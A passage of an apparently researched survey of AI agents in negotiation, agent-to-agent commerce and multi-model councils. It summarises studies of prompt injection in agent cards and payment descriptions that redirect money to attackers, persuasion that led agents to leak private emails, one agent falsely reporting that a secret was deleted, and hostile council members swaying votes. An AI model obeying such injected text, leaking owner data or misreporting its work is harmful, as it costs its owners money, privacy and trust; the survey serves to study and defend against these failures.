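More capable models seem to reach more efficient deals overall, but also to extract more from weaker ones. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues) reports this pattern across more than 5,000 games with over 30 models, covering the allocation of items, treaties and public budgets. This fits Anthropic's claim in *Project Deal* that stronger models get better deals. The best negotiating style also depends on which agents the other parties send. *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining* (Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues) analyses this choice of agent as a game.

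### Reciprocal bargaining as a remedy

Conditional cooperation protects an agent in the prisoner's dilemma, so an obvious remedy is to concede only to counterparts that concede. In *ASTRA*, Kwon, Hae and colleagues (2025) built such an agent to negotiate over camping supplies. It asks about its counterpart's preferences, then prepares each offer in three stages.

1. It compares the partner's last two offers. The partner is *generous* if it asked for less for itself than before, *greedy* if it asked for more and *neutral* if it asked for the same. The agent also judges whether the latest offer was fair.
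2. It calls a program that searches for the offers with the highest value of S_a + (1 − λ)S_p, where S_a is the agent's own score and S_p is its estimate of the partner's. A limit on S_a keeps the demand within reach.
3. It chooses among the best offers by estimating which the partner would accept and which suit its current tactic.

The weight λ makes the agent reciprocate, averaging around 0.9 with greedy partners and 0.3 with generous ones. Suppose one offer gives the agent 24 points and the partner 8, and another gives the agent 21 and the partner 16. At λ = 0.9, the first offer is worth 24.8 to the agent and the second 22.6, so it prefers the first. At λ = 0.3, the values are 29.6 and 32.2, so it prefers the second.

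The agent walks away if the partner makes no concession for three turns in a row or twice offers less than the agent's outside option despite a warning. Kwon and colleagues ran 100 simulations of each pairing, using GPT-4o for the main decisions and the partner.

| Agent | Partner | No deal | Points per deal: agent / partner | Points per game: agent / partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without ASTRA | No assigned personality | 4% | 20.75 / 16.83 | 20.12 / 16.36 |
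| With ASTRA | No assigned personality | 16% | 24.31 / 14.50 | 21.22 / 12.98 |
| With ASTRA | Told to be fair | 35% | 25.24 / 13.92 | 18.16 / 10.80 |
| With ASTRA | Told to be greedy | 85% | 24.33 / 16.20 | 7.90 / 6.68 |

Kwon and colleagues emphasise points per deal, and ASTRA raised the agent's score on that measure by about 3.6. When failed negotiations are included, the agent gained only 1.1 points and its partner lost 3.4. The agent became better at claiming value, but the pair's combined score fell.

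Against the greedy partner, the case most relevant to exploitation, ASTRA's agent did well when it reached a deal, but 85% of its negotiations failed. The averages imply that each side got 5 points when a negotiation failed. An agent that accepted every deal would have needed an average of only 8 points to beat ASTRA's average of 7.90. The main results don't include a score for the agent without ASTRA against this partner, so they can't show whether reciprocity helped or hurt.

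Walking away could still make sense if the two negotiators will meet again or if other partners hear about it. Kwon and colleagues justify the rule by reputation and future bargaining power, but each of their simulations was a single negotiation. The greedy partner averaged only 6.68 points, so a partner that learned from its results would have had reason to demand less. Tit-for-tat relies on the same adjustment when it faces an extortioner, and both strategies fail if the partner never adjusts.

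The agent also walked away from more than a third of its negotiations with partners told to be fair. These partners often held out for what they considered a fair deal, and under the three-turn rule the agent treats firmness as a reason to leave. Independently trained agents with different fair norms had a similar problem when one mistook the other's norm for defection.

A partner might also exploit how the agent recognises generosity. The agent's tactics depended more on whether the partner's demands had recently fallen than on whether the latest offer was fair. A partner could open with an extreme demand and retreat in small steps, each of which would count as generous. Kwon and colleagues didn't test this, but the seller in the machine example used a simpler version, opening at 140 and matching every concession, and took the buyer's whole surplus.

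Requiring agents only to state what they want in return helps even less. When Cosentino and colleagues required this before each concession, individual offers looked more strategic, but the final deals were no more efficient. ASTRA may have gained more per deal because it calculated each offer's value, though the two studies used different tasks and measures. Neither study shows that a reciprocal agent would resist exploitation by a counterpart that had studied its rules.

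## Agents that trade and call each other as tools

Besides bargaining, an agent in a transaction has to choose a counterpart, tell it about the task, pay it and use what it delivers. An agent that negotiates well can still lose money at any of these steps.

Suppose the buyer of the machine now needs its 40-page manual in German by Friday. The buyer's agent hires a translation agent that belongs to another company. The two could communicate through *Agent2Agent* (A2A), a protocol that lets agents with different owners describe their services and exchange tasks. Google introduced A2A in 2025 and later contributed it to a Linux Foundation project, according to *Agent-Canary-Mas* (2026).

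### One transaction, step by step

The buyer's agent first needs a list of translators. A2A has no search service, so the addresses may come from a registry, the owner's settings or a standard location on each provider's website. If the agent accepts a registry's list without checks, whoever controls the registry decides which companies the agent considers. In *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms*, Louck (2026) studied three platforms on which agents buy services. Two of them, CoralOS and Fetch.ai's uAgents, accepted registry entries without verifying a signature, so an attacker who took over the registry could send agents to a service of the attacker's choice. A signature check would catch this substitution, but the agent would also need a second list to detect a registry that favours companies that pay for a high position.

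Each provider describes itself in an *agent card*, a file with its name, skills, request address and accepted login methods. Parts of the card are free text, which the buyer's language model reads when it decides which provider to hire. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) describes ten ways to manipulate this text. For example, a provider can exaggerate its accuracy, list skills it doesn't have or insert instructions for the model that reads the card. Instead of trusting the cards, the buyer's agent could ask three candidates to translate the same half page, then compare the results.

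Once the agent has chosen a translator, it sends a message with the task. The translator needs only the manual and a delivery date, but it is easiest for the agent to send everything it has, including the emails about the manual and the $400 budget. The emails may mention a product that the firm hasn't announced, and a translator that knows the budget may quote $400. A program can remove the extra information before the message is sent, although the request itself still reveals something, as the headphone shoppers' questions did.

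In A2A, the job is a *task* with a status, and the output is an *artifact* that other agents may use or pass on. The translator's agent reports when the task is complete. If the buyer's agent accepts that report without checking the artifact, it may miss its chance to reject bad work, or pass on a file that contains instructions for the next agent. To check the translation, the buyer's agent can compare its numbers and safety warnings with those in the original, and have another model translate a few paragraphs back into the original language.

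The agent then has to pay. Google's *Agent Payments Protocol* (AP2) records the user's intent, the contents of the cart and the payment in three signed *mandates*, which together form a trail from what the user wanted to what the agent bought. A trusting agent pays whatever account the last message names before it has inspected the file. It loses the money if someone has substituted the account, and it loses its leverage if the work is poor. It could check that the account belongs to the company it hired and hold back part of the fee until the translation passes inspection. A spending limit in code would cap the loss but wouldn't detect either problem.

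Finally, the agent acts on the result by sending the German manual to a printer. Acting on a faulty result can cost far more than the service did. If a wrong figure in a $200 translation forces the firm to reprint 5,000 manuals at $3 each, the error costs $15,000. How carefully an agent checks a result should therefore depend on how it will use the result as well as how much it paid.

### What the protocols verify

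A2A and AP2 deal mainly with identity and authorization. The table shows what each kind of check can establish.

| Check | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signature on an agent card (optional) | The provider published this card and nobody has altered it | Whether the description is true |
| Login (optional in A2A) | The other agent controls the account it claims | Whether it will act honestly |
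| Permission check | The caller may request this operation | Whether the operation benefits the owner |
| AP2 mandates | The parties authorized this purchase on these terms | Whether the price is fair and the work is good |

These checks are good at stopping impostors. If another company copied the translator's card and changed the payment address, a signature could reveal it. But every signature will still be valid when the translator itself claims 99% accuracy and delivers careless work. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues note that the A2A specification gives rules for a card's format but no guidance on judging whether the card is trustworthy.

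A list of approved providers helps only while those providers remain trustworthy. An attacker who breaks into an approved company's website can replace its card and exploit the trust customers already have in the company. An attacker who can't break in can still register a cheap domain and publish a card there.

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues also built a filter that checks a card's format, searches it for suspicious wording and has a language model judge its meaning. When they planted manipulations in real cards, the best judge model caught 97.0% of the manipulations and wrongly flagged 1.7% of the harmless cards. On a separate set of synthetic cards, nine judge models caught between 25.8% and 92.3% of the attacks, so the filter's detection rate depends heavily on which model its operator chooses.

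If 1 card in 100 contained an attack, nearly two thirds of the warnings from even the best of these filters would be false alarms. The benchmark also used only fixed attacks, whereas a dishonest provider could rewrite its card until it passed the filter. Open hiring through A2A seems uncommon so far, since a search of 36.1 million web domains found only 310 public cards.

Signed payment records, called mandates, don't protect an agent's choice of what to buy. In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi and Zhu (2026) used prompt injection to manipulate the product ranking of a shopping agent built on AP2 and to extract user data. If injected text leads an agent to choose an overpriced product, the mandates will record the purchase as properly authorized.

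The software may also fail to carry out the checks its designers intended. Louck found 33 vulnerabilities (11 in CoralOS, 8 in uAgents and 14 in AP2's sample code) and calls them *structural* because they can be exploited whatever language model the agent uses. When CoralOS hired an agent from another server, for instance, it accepted whatever payment address that server returned. In AP2's code, two simultaneous requests could both redeem the same payment token. Three of the AP2 problems come from the specification itself, including one that leaves restrictions on the payee unenforced.

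Louck reports a 100% success rate for the structural attacks tested on live systems, but only for an attacker who already runs a rogue service, can read the system's logs or can time requests exactly. Without exact timing, simultaneous requests spent the same money twice in 30% to 57% of trials. Louck established nearly all the AP2 findings by analysing code, and the payment demonstrations stopped before any real money moved.

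Google's bug-reward programme declined the AP2 reports because of the tier it assigned them, so the rejection doesn't settle whether they are correct. The other two developers hadn't replied when Louck published the preprint in July 2026. The study identifies opportunities for a dishonest service to steal but doesn't document an actual theft.

Developers can fix most structural problems with ordinary security measures. Louck placed a program between the agents and the services to verify signatures, tie payment addresses to identities and prevent double payments. Among attacks that passed through the program, it reduced the success rate to zero for four of the five structural classes. But it can't judge whether a service's description is misleading, because that depends on what the words mean.

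### The price of a weaker agent

People may not notice when their agent gets a bad price. Anthropic examined this in Project Deal by running four copies of a market in parallel, with agents trading on behalf of its employees. In two copies, including the one that produced the 186 deals, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Anthropic told participants about the difference only after they had answered a survey.

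| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals per participant | 2.07 more |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Chance of selling a listed item | 6.6 percentage points higher (not statistically significant) |

The average price was $20.05, so a buyer or seller with the weaker agent lost about an eighth of the price. Some differences were much larger. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Opus listed a lab-grown ruby at $60, attracted several bidders and sold it for $65, while Haiku listed it at $40 and sold it for $35 after the buyer negotiated.

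Instructions mattered less than the model. Participants who told their agents to bargain aggressively were not significantly more likely to sell their items and didn't pay less for what they bought. Their items sold for about $6 more, but almost all of that was because they had set higher asking prices.

Participants showed little sign in the survey of noticing their disadvantage. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for Opus deals and 4.06 for Haiku deals. These averages could hide some perceived unfairness if the ends of the scale stood for seller and buyer, because a 3 for a Haiku sale and a 5 for a Haiku purchase would average to a fair 4.

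The participants' rankings are better evidence. Twenty-eight people had Opus trade for them in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. After seeing both sets of results, 17 preferred Opus's and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be due to chance. In an ordinary market, they would have had no second set of results to compare.

Exploitation would require Opus to gain by adapting to Haiku's weaknesses, so a worse price isn't necessarily exploitation. The seller who got $38 for a broken bike may well have been happy to be rid of it. Opus may also have set higher prices no matter which model was buying.

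One result is compatible with this. Opus sellers got $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, a difference of $5.55. But when Anthropic compared sales of the same items, Haiku buyers paid only $2.45 more. The rest of the difference might mean Opus sellers did especially well against weak buyers, or just that Opus sellers and Haiku buyers traded more expensive items. An experimenter could find out by having one seller offer identical goods to both models many times, with and without a chance to learn from earlier sales.

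Project Deal shows that people can lose money to a more capable AI counterpart and may not notice. Anthropic did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial, so the results do not show how much people would lose to a counterpart that tried to exploit their agent.

### Misleading offers in a simulated market

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study by Microsoft researchers, simulates a market that includes dishonest sellers. Customers' agents search for restaurants or building contractors, exchange messages with businesses' agents, receive offers and pay. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, all fictional.

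A purchase is worth something to the customer only if it includes every item and amenity they want. If it does, its value is twice the average price of the items. A meal that costs $11 on average is then worth $22, so a customer who pays $9 for it at a suitable restaurant gains $13. If the restaurant lacks the outdoor seating the customer asked for, the customer loses the full $9.

The agents could do this job under good conditions. When the search returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total gain for customers. In a separate experiment, the researchers added one of five manipulations to business descriptions:

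- false awards and certificates
- invented reviews and popularity claims
- frightening claims about competitors
- a simple prompt injection
- a stronger injection presented as an emergency

The manipulations hardly affected Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also mostly resisted them, although the stronger prompt injection had some success with Gemini in the restaurant market. With GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, injections often diverted all the payments to the manipulative business. False awards and reviews also won extra orders from the GPT-OSS and Qwen agents.

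The test measured payments to manipulative businesses, not customers' losses. If a restaurant with a fake award serves the right meal at a normal price, its competitors lose an order but the customer may lose nothing. The customer is worse off if the award makes the agent overlook a higher price or a missing amenity.

A business can also gain an advantage just by replying quickly. The models chose the first offer they received in 60% to 100% of cases. GPT-4.1 chose later offers most often, but it still picked the first contractor's offer 60% of the time and the third contractor's only 13.3%.

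Suppose the first offer for the $11 meal is $15, and offers of $11 and $9 arrive a moment later. If the agent accepts the first offer, the customer gains $7 instead of the $13 available from the $9 offer. Bansal and colleagues measured which offers the agents chose, but not whether fast sellers could charge more, so the size of this loss is unknown. Waiting for several offers before deciding would be a simple precaution.

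Customers gained less when the search returned more businesses. With 100 businesses instead of three, the total gain fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. The researchers suspect that longer lists included more unsuitable businesses, and that the agents accepted early offers from them.

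The sellers in this market were AI agents, but the researchers had written the manipulative descriptions in advance, and no seller learned from earlier sales. A real business could test several descriptions and keep whichever brought in the most orders, so an agent that resisted these five might still be manipulated by a different one.

Louck tested a more direct manipulation, in which a payment service's description contained an instruction for the agent to send the money to an attacker's account. The instruction appeared as a compliance rule, a technical override or an order from an authority. Louck ran 180 trials on each of eight models.

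| Model | Chose the attacker's account |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% |
| Mistral Large | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 68% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% |

Losing the whole payment is worse than ordering from a restaurant with fake reviews. Louck attributes the differences between models to alignment training, which teaches a model how to behave, because the small Claude 3 Haiku resisted while the larger GPT-4o often didn't. But the experiment compared finished models, so it can't isolate the effect of any part of their training.

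Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of the manipulations in the simulated market, but it followed Louck's instruction every time. A developer who had seen only the market result might have thought it safe to let the model make payments. In both tests, the attack was a fixed text rather than an AI counterpart that adapted to the target's answers.

### Agents that obeyed strangers

The losses that most resemble deliberate exploitation were to humans. Wall Street Journal journalists used persuasion to empty their newsroom's AI-run shop of real goods. Unlike the sellers in the simulated market, they could change their approach as they went along. But a single shop can't show how often such persuasion works, or whether an AI customer would have done as well.

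In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) documented this kind of persuasion in detail. They set up six agents with OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to tools, memory and messaging. Four agents used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had a human owner, its own virtual machine, an email account and access to the chat service Discord. The agents could run commands and edit their own instructions. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to find the agents' weaknesses.

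People other than the owner could write to the agents, and the agents did most of what these people asked unless it looked harmful. The two Claude agents listed, created and transferred files for a stranger, even when the request had no clear purpose. The owner pays for the computation even when such a task is harmless.

In another case, a researcher complained to an agent named Ash about lost emails, rejected every solution it suggested and accused it of violating privacy. Ash apologised. The researcher then said that time was running out and asked for a table of recent emails. Ash sent a list of 124, most of them unrelated to the researcher, and later the full text of nine unrelated messages. The accusation and the urgency may have made Ash more likely to comply, but the study didn't test what Ash would do if someone simply asked for the list.

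An agent named Jarvis had access to its fictional owner's mailbox, which contained a social security number, bank details and medical information. Jarvis refused a direct request for the number, but when a researcher who wasn't the owner asked for the full emails, it sent them with all these details included. The buyer's agent in the manual example would make a similar mistake if it refused to state its budget but attached the emails that mentioned it. Software that scans outgoing messages for such details would be a better safeguard than the agent's judgement of each request.

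Ash also gave a false report of its own work. A researcher had emailed it a fictional password and asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting single messages, so, with the researcher's approval, it reset its whole email setup and reported that the secret was gone. A look at the mailbox was enough to disprove this, because the message was still on the email provider's server. The owner had to reinstall Ash's email. Nobody gained from the incident, but it shows why an agent that hires another should check the result itself.

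Some attempts failed. The agents recognised a policy violation in instructions broadcast to several of them, refused to help forge emails and rejected an attempt at social manipulation. They also kept to the interface they had for changing data instead of editing the files directly, and coordinated with each other when someone tried to browse their configuration files. One of the Claude agents became suspicious and declined to arrange a meeting with its owner, but only after it had revealed the owner's private email address.

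Shapira and colleagues wanted to find out whether such failures could happen, not how often. The agents had unrestricted tools and the software was at an early stage, so a well-secured deployment might prevent many of these cases. A mail program that gave full access only to the verified owner would have stopped both disclosures, however persuasive the stranger was.

Ash wrote about the password incident on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and an agent from outside the laboratory put Ash on an "arrests" list for stealing credentials. But the researcher had given Ash the password and asked Ash to delete it. There is no sign that the accuser wanted to profit, but a dishonest competitor could make similar accusations to turn customers' agents away from a rival.

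## AI councils with an unreliable member

An owner who doesn't want to rely on one agent's judgement can ask a group of models, called an *AI council*, and combine their answers. Suppose the firm that ordered the German manual asks five models whether the translation is good enough to print. The translation company benefits if they say yes, and it may have taken control of one of them with an instruction hidden in the file. If that model persuades enough of the others, the firm prints a faulty manual.

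### How a council reaches an answer

In a typical council, the members first answer separately, then discuss the question or rank one another's answers. Finally, they vote, or a *chair* (another model) writes the joint answer. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy built a small example called llm-council. In his description, quoted in Language Log's *LLM Council*, models from several developers answer a question and rank one another's work before a "Chairman" model responds. According to VentureBeat, the members see each other's answers without names, and the chair receives both the answers and the rankings.

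Commercial versions differ in which steps they include. Microsoft's research tool, Researcher, has a Council mode in which an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model each write a full report without discussion. A separate judge model then summarises where the reports agree and differ (gauravanand, 2026, *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher*). Users can read both reports in full, but the mode is available only in an early-access programme. xAI's *Multi Agent* describes a test service in which 4 or 16 agents discuss a query and a leader writes the answer. By default, users see only the leader's output, so they can't tell which agent introduced a false claim.

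A single model can act as a council. Duke University's *Using an AI council to improve reasoning verification and decision making* (2026) explains how to set this up using only prompts that assign roles such as a skeptic and a citation checker.

A hostile member can do damage at each stage:

- When members answer separately, it can vote for the wrong answer.
- In the discussion, it can talk honest members out of the right answer.
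- When members rank answers, it can put the best one last.
- When a chair writes the result, it can mislead the chair or slip instructions into its own contribution.

When a council picks the answer with the best average rank, one dishonest ranking can change the result. Suppose three honest members rank answer X first, first and second, and answer Y second, second and first. X has the better average rank, 1.33 against 1.67. If a hostile fourth member ranks Y first and X fourth, the averages become 2.0 for X and 1.5 for Y, and Y wins.

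*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) describes a test of the last stage. One of four agents has a private goal and advises an orchestrator, the agent that makes the decisions. The hostile agent can't change anything itself, so it has to get the orchestrator to act for it. In some cases the attacker can also change the model name that the orchestrator sees next to the advice.

### What one hostile vote costs

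Suppose each of the five models judges the translation correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if at least three members are right, which has a probability of

10 · 0.7³ · 0.3² + 5 · 0.7⁴ · 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.837.

If one member always votes wrong, at least three of the other four have to be right. The probability falls to

4 · 0.7³ · 0.3 + 0.7⁴ = 0.652.

The firm would then do better to ask one honest model. If the hostile member's arguments also cut the others' accuracy to 60%, the council is right only 47.5% of the time, slightly worse than chance. In this example, the hostile member's arguments lower the council's accuracy almost as much as its vote does.

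Whether members make mistakes independently matters a great deal, and copies of one model tend to make the same ones. The table compares the independent case with the extreme in which the honest members always give the same answer.

| Council of five | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, identical answers |
|---|---|---|
| All honest | 83.7% | 70% |
| One always votes wrong | 65.2% | 70% |
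| One votes wrong and cuts the others' accuracy to 60% | 47.5% | 60% |

A council of five identical members gains nothing from voting, but a single wrong vote can't change its decision because the other four always outvote it. The bigger danger is that an argument or hidden instruction that works on one copy will probably work on the rest, so the council may have five hostile members instead of one.

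Copies of the same model can act alike. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that when 30 agents running the same model started building a game at the same time, 18 of them gave their code branch the same name. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and often different models.

Using different models doesn't make errors independent, however. In *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices*, Stan and Napoletano (2026) tested councils of a Google, a Microsoft and an OpenAI model on yes/no claims. The members were right about 74%, 68% and 68% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 78% of the time, but it was right only 73.4% of the time, no better than the best member alone. When all three members agreed, they were wrong 18% of the time, compared with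 the roughly 7% expected from independent errors. Part of that gap may come from the discussion, which can lead members to agree on a wrong answer.

### How easily members give way

The drop from 70% to 60% in the example is an assumption. Several experiments have measured how often models abandon their answers under pressure, but all of them used laboratory groups, often with small models and scripted peers, so their rates may not apply to deployed councils.

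Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, had four small open-weight models answer multiple-choice questions, see the answers of six simulated peers, and answer again. In the baseline, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. The models then abandoned 15.6% of their initially correct answers, compared with 62.9% when all six peers gave the same wrong answer. Correct peers had a much smaller effect, raising the share of wrong answers that models corrected from 32.7% to 51.5%.

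The comparison slightly disadvantages the correct peers, because the questions a model gets wrong at first are probably harder. The simulated peers also gave no reasons, and reasons would have helped more in solving a hard question than in casting doubt on an easy one. The averages also combine very different results for individual models. Unanimous wrong peers raised the share of correct answers that Qwen2.5-7B abandoned from 4.1% to 95.5%, but for Gemma-2-9B the share rose only from 10.5% to 18.4%.

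Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, found much less conformity. Across 12 open-weight models, seven peers who all gave the same wrong answer won the model over in 13.3% of trials, and in 6.7% when the model reasoned first. What the researchers said about the peers changed the result:

| Description of the seven wrong peers | Model adopted their answer |
|---|---|
| No description | 13.3% |
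| Same group as the model | 16.7% |
| Different group | 7.6% |
| "Safety-aligned" | 19.6% |
| Not safety-aligned | 6.2% |

The groups could be arbitrary, such as "blue" and "green". An attacker could then gain influence just by claiming the right label, unless the council verifies it.

An honest ally didn't reliably reduce the models' conformity. In Solomon Asch's experiments on people, one person who gave the right answer cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. For the models, a correct ally from the majority's group made no difference. When the wrong majority belonged to the model's group and the correct ally didn't, conformity rose to 21.4%. This increase largely disappeared with reasoning.

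In both studies, all or nearly all of the peers were wrong, so the studies show what happens once a hostile member has won over the others or controls several seats, but not what one liar can do among honest members. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) suggests that a lone liar struggles once the others agree on the truth. Agents who started in a correct majority reached the right answer more than 97% of the time. When the initial consensus was wrong, Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected itself in 34.4% of cases, GPT-5 mini in 30.0% and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in 3.6%. A hostile member therefore gains most by tipping the initial majority toward a wrong answer. In the five-member example, its vote does this on 18.5% of questions.

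A group can abandon its best answer because the majority favors a worse one, even if no agent is hostile. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) distinguishes cases in which an agent followed the majority to a better answer from cases in which it followed the majority to a worse one. A single switch to a worse answer could erase what the group had gained by working together. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that debating with a weak model could make a stronger one perform worse than it would have alone, and that longer debates sometimes increased the harm.

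Copies of one model can also abandon good answers when they debate. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), copies of Qwen2.5-7B that debated hard exam questions reached 60.7% accuracy, compared with 66.7% when the model revised its own work. Both methods beat a single attempt, so the improvement came from the extra rounds rather than from debating with other copies.

Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, studied longer exposure to hostile members. Twelve copies of Llama-3.1-8B met in pairs over repeated rounds and decided whether to escalate or dismiss a security alert. After 15 rounds, the researchers replaced some of the agents with attackers that always dismissed the alert. In one test, a moderate number of attackers raised the honest agents' average probability of dismissal by 21 percentage points when agents could see only each other's decisions. When agents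 could also see the honest agents' one-sentence reasons, the attack had almost no effect.

In a larger attack, with six attackers among the twelve agents, visible reasons kept the honest agents from mostly dismissing the alert for 20 rounds but not for 60. After the researchers replaced the attackers with honest agents, the average returned close to its original level, whether the attack had lasted 5 rounds or 30. The prompt rewarded agents for matching their partners, and the alert was a borderline case, so the experiment is better evidence of how influence spreads than of how often models would ignore a clear threat.

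### Lying scouts and hidden facts

A member that distrusts everyone would resist these pressures, but it would also ignore honest members that know something it doesn't. Anthropic tested both sides of this problem in August 2026.

In the first experiment, a listener made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it couldn't see. It relied on four scripted scouts that reported overlapping parts of the truth. One scout lied at a set rate about facts that affected the decisions. Nobody told the listener that a scout might lie, but a careful listener could find out because false reports eventually contradicted honest ones. Newer models generally did better. As the scout lied more often, the routing accuracy of Claude Sonnet models fell to 62%, while that of the more capable Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

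The second experiment used *hidden profiles*, in which the facts that everyone knows favour the wrong choice. Suppose four agents are choosing between two job candidates, A and B. All four know the same three strengths of A, and each also knows one different strength of B. If all strengths count equally, each agent would vote for A based on what it knows. If the agents pool their knowledge, they will choose B, which has four strengths to A's three.

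Anthropic ran 400 such decisions per model in groups of four. In Mythos 5 groups, a majority chose the better option about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for the other models' groups. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly 100% of the time. The groups failed because agents didn't volunteer facts only they had, didn't press them once the others agreed, or didn't believe the one agent who raised them.

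Anthropic argues that making agents more or less suspicious in general can't fix both problems. If every agent ignored claims made by only one member, the lying scout would have no influence, but the group would also miss all four of candidate B's strengths. If every agent believed every claim, the group would learn of those strengths but also accept the scout's lies. An agent needs to decide whom to trust on which point, using signs such as past contradictions or an interest in the outcome.

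The two skills don't have to conflict, since Mythos 5 did well in both experiments. However, the scouts followed a script and lied at a fixed rate, and nobody in the hidden-profile groups tried to deceive the others. Neither experiment included a liar who claimed to hold the one decisive fact. That member would be the hardest for a council to handle, because it would look exactly like an honest member who held a hidden fact.

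### Voting first and weighting by record

The simplest way to limit persuasion is to collect votes before the members talk. In the five-member example, this raises the council's accuracy from 47.5% back to 65.2%. Soffer and colleagues also recommend getting independent answers first. But an early vote still counts the hostile member's vote, and in a hidden profile it records the wrong majority before anyone has shared the facts that would change it.

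Another remedy is to give more weight to members with a better record. Stan and Napoletano tested this on their councils of three, in which one or two members followed instructions to argue for the most defensible wrong answer and blend in with the rest. The table shows accuracy on yes/no claims.

| How the council decided | No hostile member | One of three hostile | Two of three hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
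| Majority vote | 73.4% | 57.3% | 36.9% |
| A chair that combined the members' answers | 71.8% | 56.1% | 48.3% |
| Weighting by each member's record | 75.1% | 79.4% | 73.4% |
| Weighting by each member's pattern of errors | 75.8% | 81.2% | 89.2% |
| A separate model that ignored the council | 78.8% | 78.8% | 78.8% |

In a yes/no vote, a member who is right with probability r gets a weight of log(r/(1 − r)). The weight is 0.85 at 70%, zero at 50%, because the vote then carries no information, and −1.39 at 20%. Suppose an honest member with a 70% record votes that the translation is fine, and two hostile members with 20% records vote that it isn't. The majority answer is no, but the weighted totals are 0.85 for yes and −2.77 for no, so the council answers yes. A member who is usually wrong about yes/no questions is useful once the council knows it, which is why accuracy sometimes rose when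 hostile members joined.

Weighting members by their record worked even better without the discussion. With two hostile members, it was right about 74% of the time after all three rounds, but 93% of the time when it used only the first answers. The hostile members' arguments had changed honest members' minds, and the weights couldn't undo that. Magistrali and Shani found that honest agents did better when they could read one another's reasons, but the attackers in their study could at most repeat a fixed justification, while the attackers here wrote new arguments for each claim.

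To learn the weights, the council needs about 25 questions with known answers. The method also depends on the hostile member misbehaving on those questions and continuing to do so from the same seat. Stan and Napoletano found that attackers who moved from seat to seat could defeat the method, and that an attacker who behaved well at first kept the council's trust until the council updated its weights.

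A commercial attacker has a reason to lie selectively. Suppose the member that serves the translation company is right 96% of the time and lies only about that company's work. Its weight is about 3.2, compared with 0.85 for each of the four honest members. When it lies, it outweighs any three of them, so the council is right only if all four are right. This happens 24% of the time, whereas a council with equal votes would be right 65.2% of the time. The firm could leave out members with a stake in the question, but it might not know that the company had captured a member.

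### Checking the evidence

A council can also record where each claim came from. If four members say that the translation passed a safety review, and all four read this on the translator's website, the council has only one source, which has an interest in the claim. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) studies a similar problem in the memory of individual agents, where an attacker can make a false claim look confirmed by getting the agent to summarise it or a trusted tool to repeat it. It argues that software has to attach the source when the agent first stores the claim, because later copies may not show where it came from. *PropGuard* (2026) traces errors after they occur by checking whether a compromised agent got the error from a message, a tool or its memory, or produced it itself. Neither method can establish whether the original source was honest.

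The last remedy is a chair that checks evidence instead of combining opinions. Stan and Napoletano's chair combined opinions, which gave little protection even though it was a stronger model than any of the members. On medical questions with three possible answers and one hostile member, it did worse than a plain vote (38.0% against 44.2%) because it judged each argument afresh and the hostile member argued well. The separate model in the last row of the table built and scored its own arguments for and against each possible answer. It was the most accurate option when nobody was hostile, and an attacker on the council couldn't affect it because it never read what the members wrote. But when the researchers put the same kind of attacker inside its process, its accuracy also fell, especially on questions with more possible answers.

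Microsoft offers this kind of checking commercially in Researcher's Critique mode, where one model drafts a report and a second checks that reliable sources support its main claims. According to gauravanand, this raised the factual accuracy score by 2.58 points over a single model in Microsoft's own tests. Those tests measured ordinary research quality and had no hostile participant, so they don't show whether the reviewer would catch a model trying to mislead it.

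For a hidden profile, the chair would do best to ask members for facts instead of votes, since Anthropic's single agents were almost always right when they had all the facts. The chair then depends on members to report those facts truthfully, but it can sometimes check what they report. For the manual, it could ask each member to list every missing or mistranslated safety warning, then look up each one in the original. A false complaint would fail that check. If the captured member reported no problems, the chair could still act on a real problem that only one honest member had found.

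## Measuring how exploitable an agent is

To measure an agent's exploitability, a tester has to compare how well the agent does against an ordinary counterpart with how well it does against one that has adapted to it. The firm with the German manual could test its council on translations whose errors it already knows, but a negotiation has no such answer key.

### Gain, loss and the outside option

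Let π be the target's policy, φ₀ the policy of an ordinary counterpart, and φ* the counterpart's best response to π. If u_a and u_t are the average payoffs of the attacker and the target, then:

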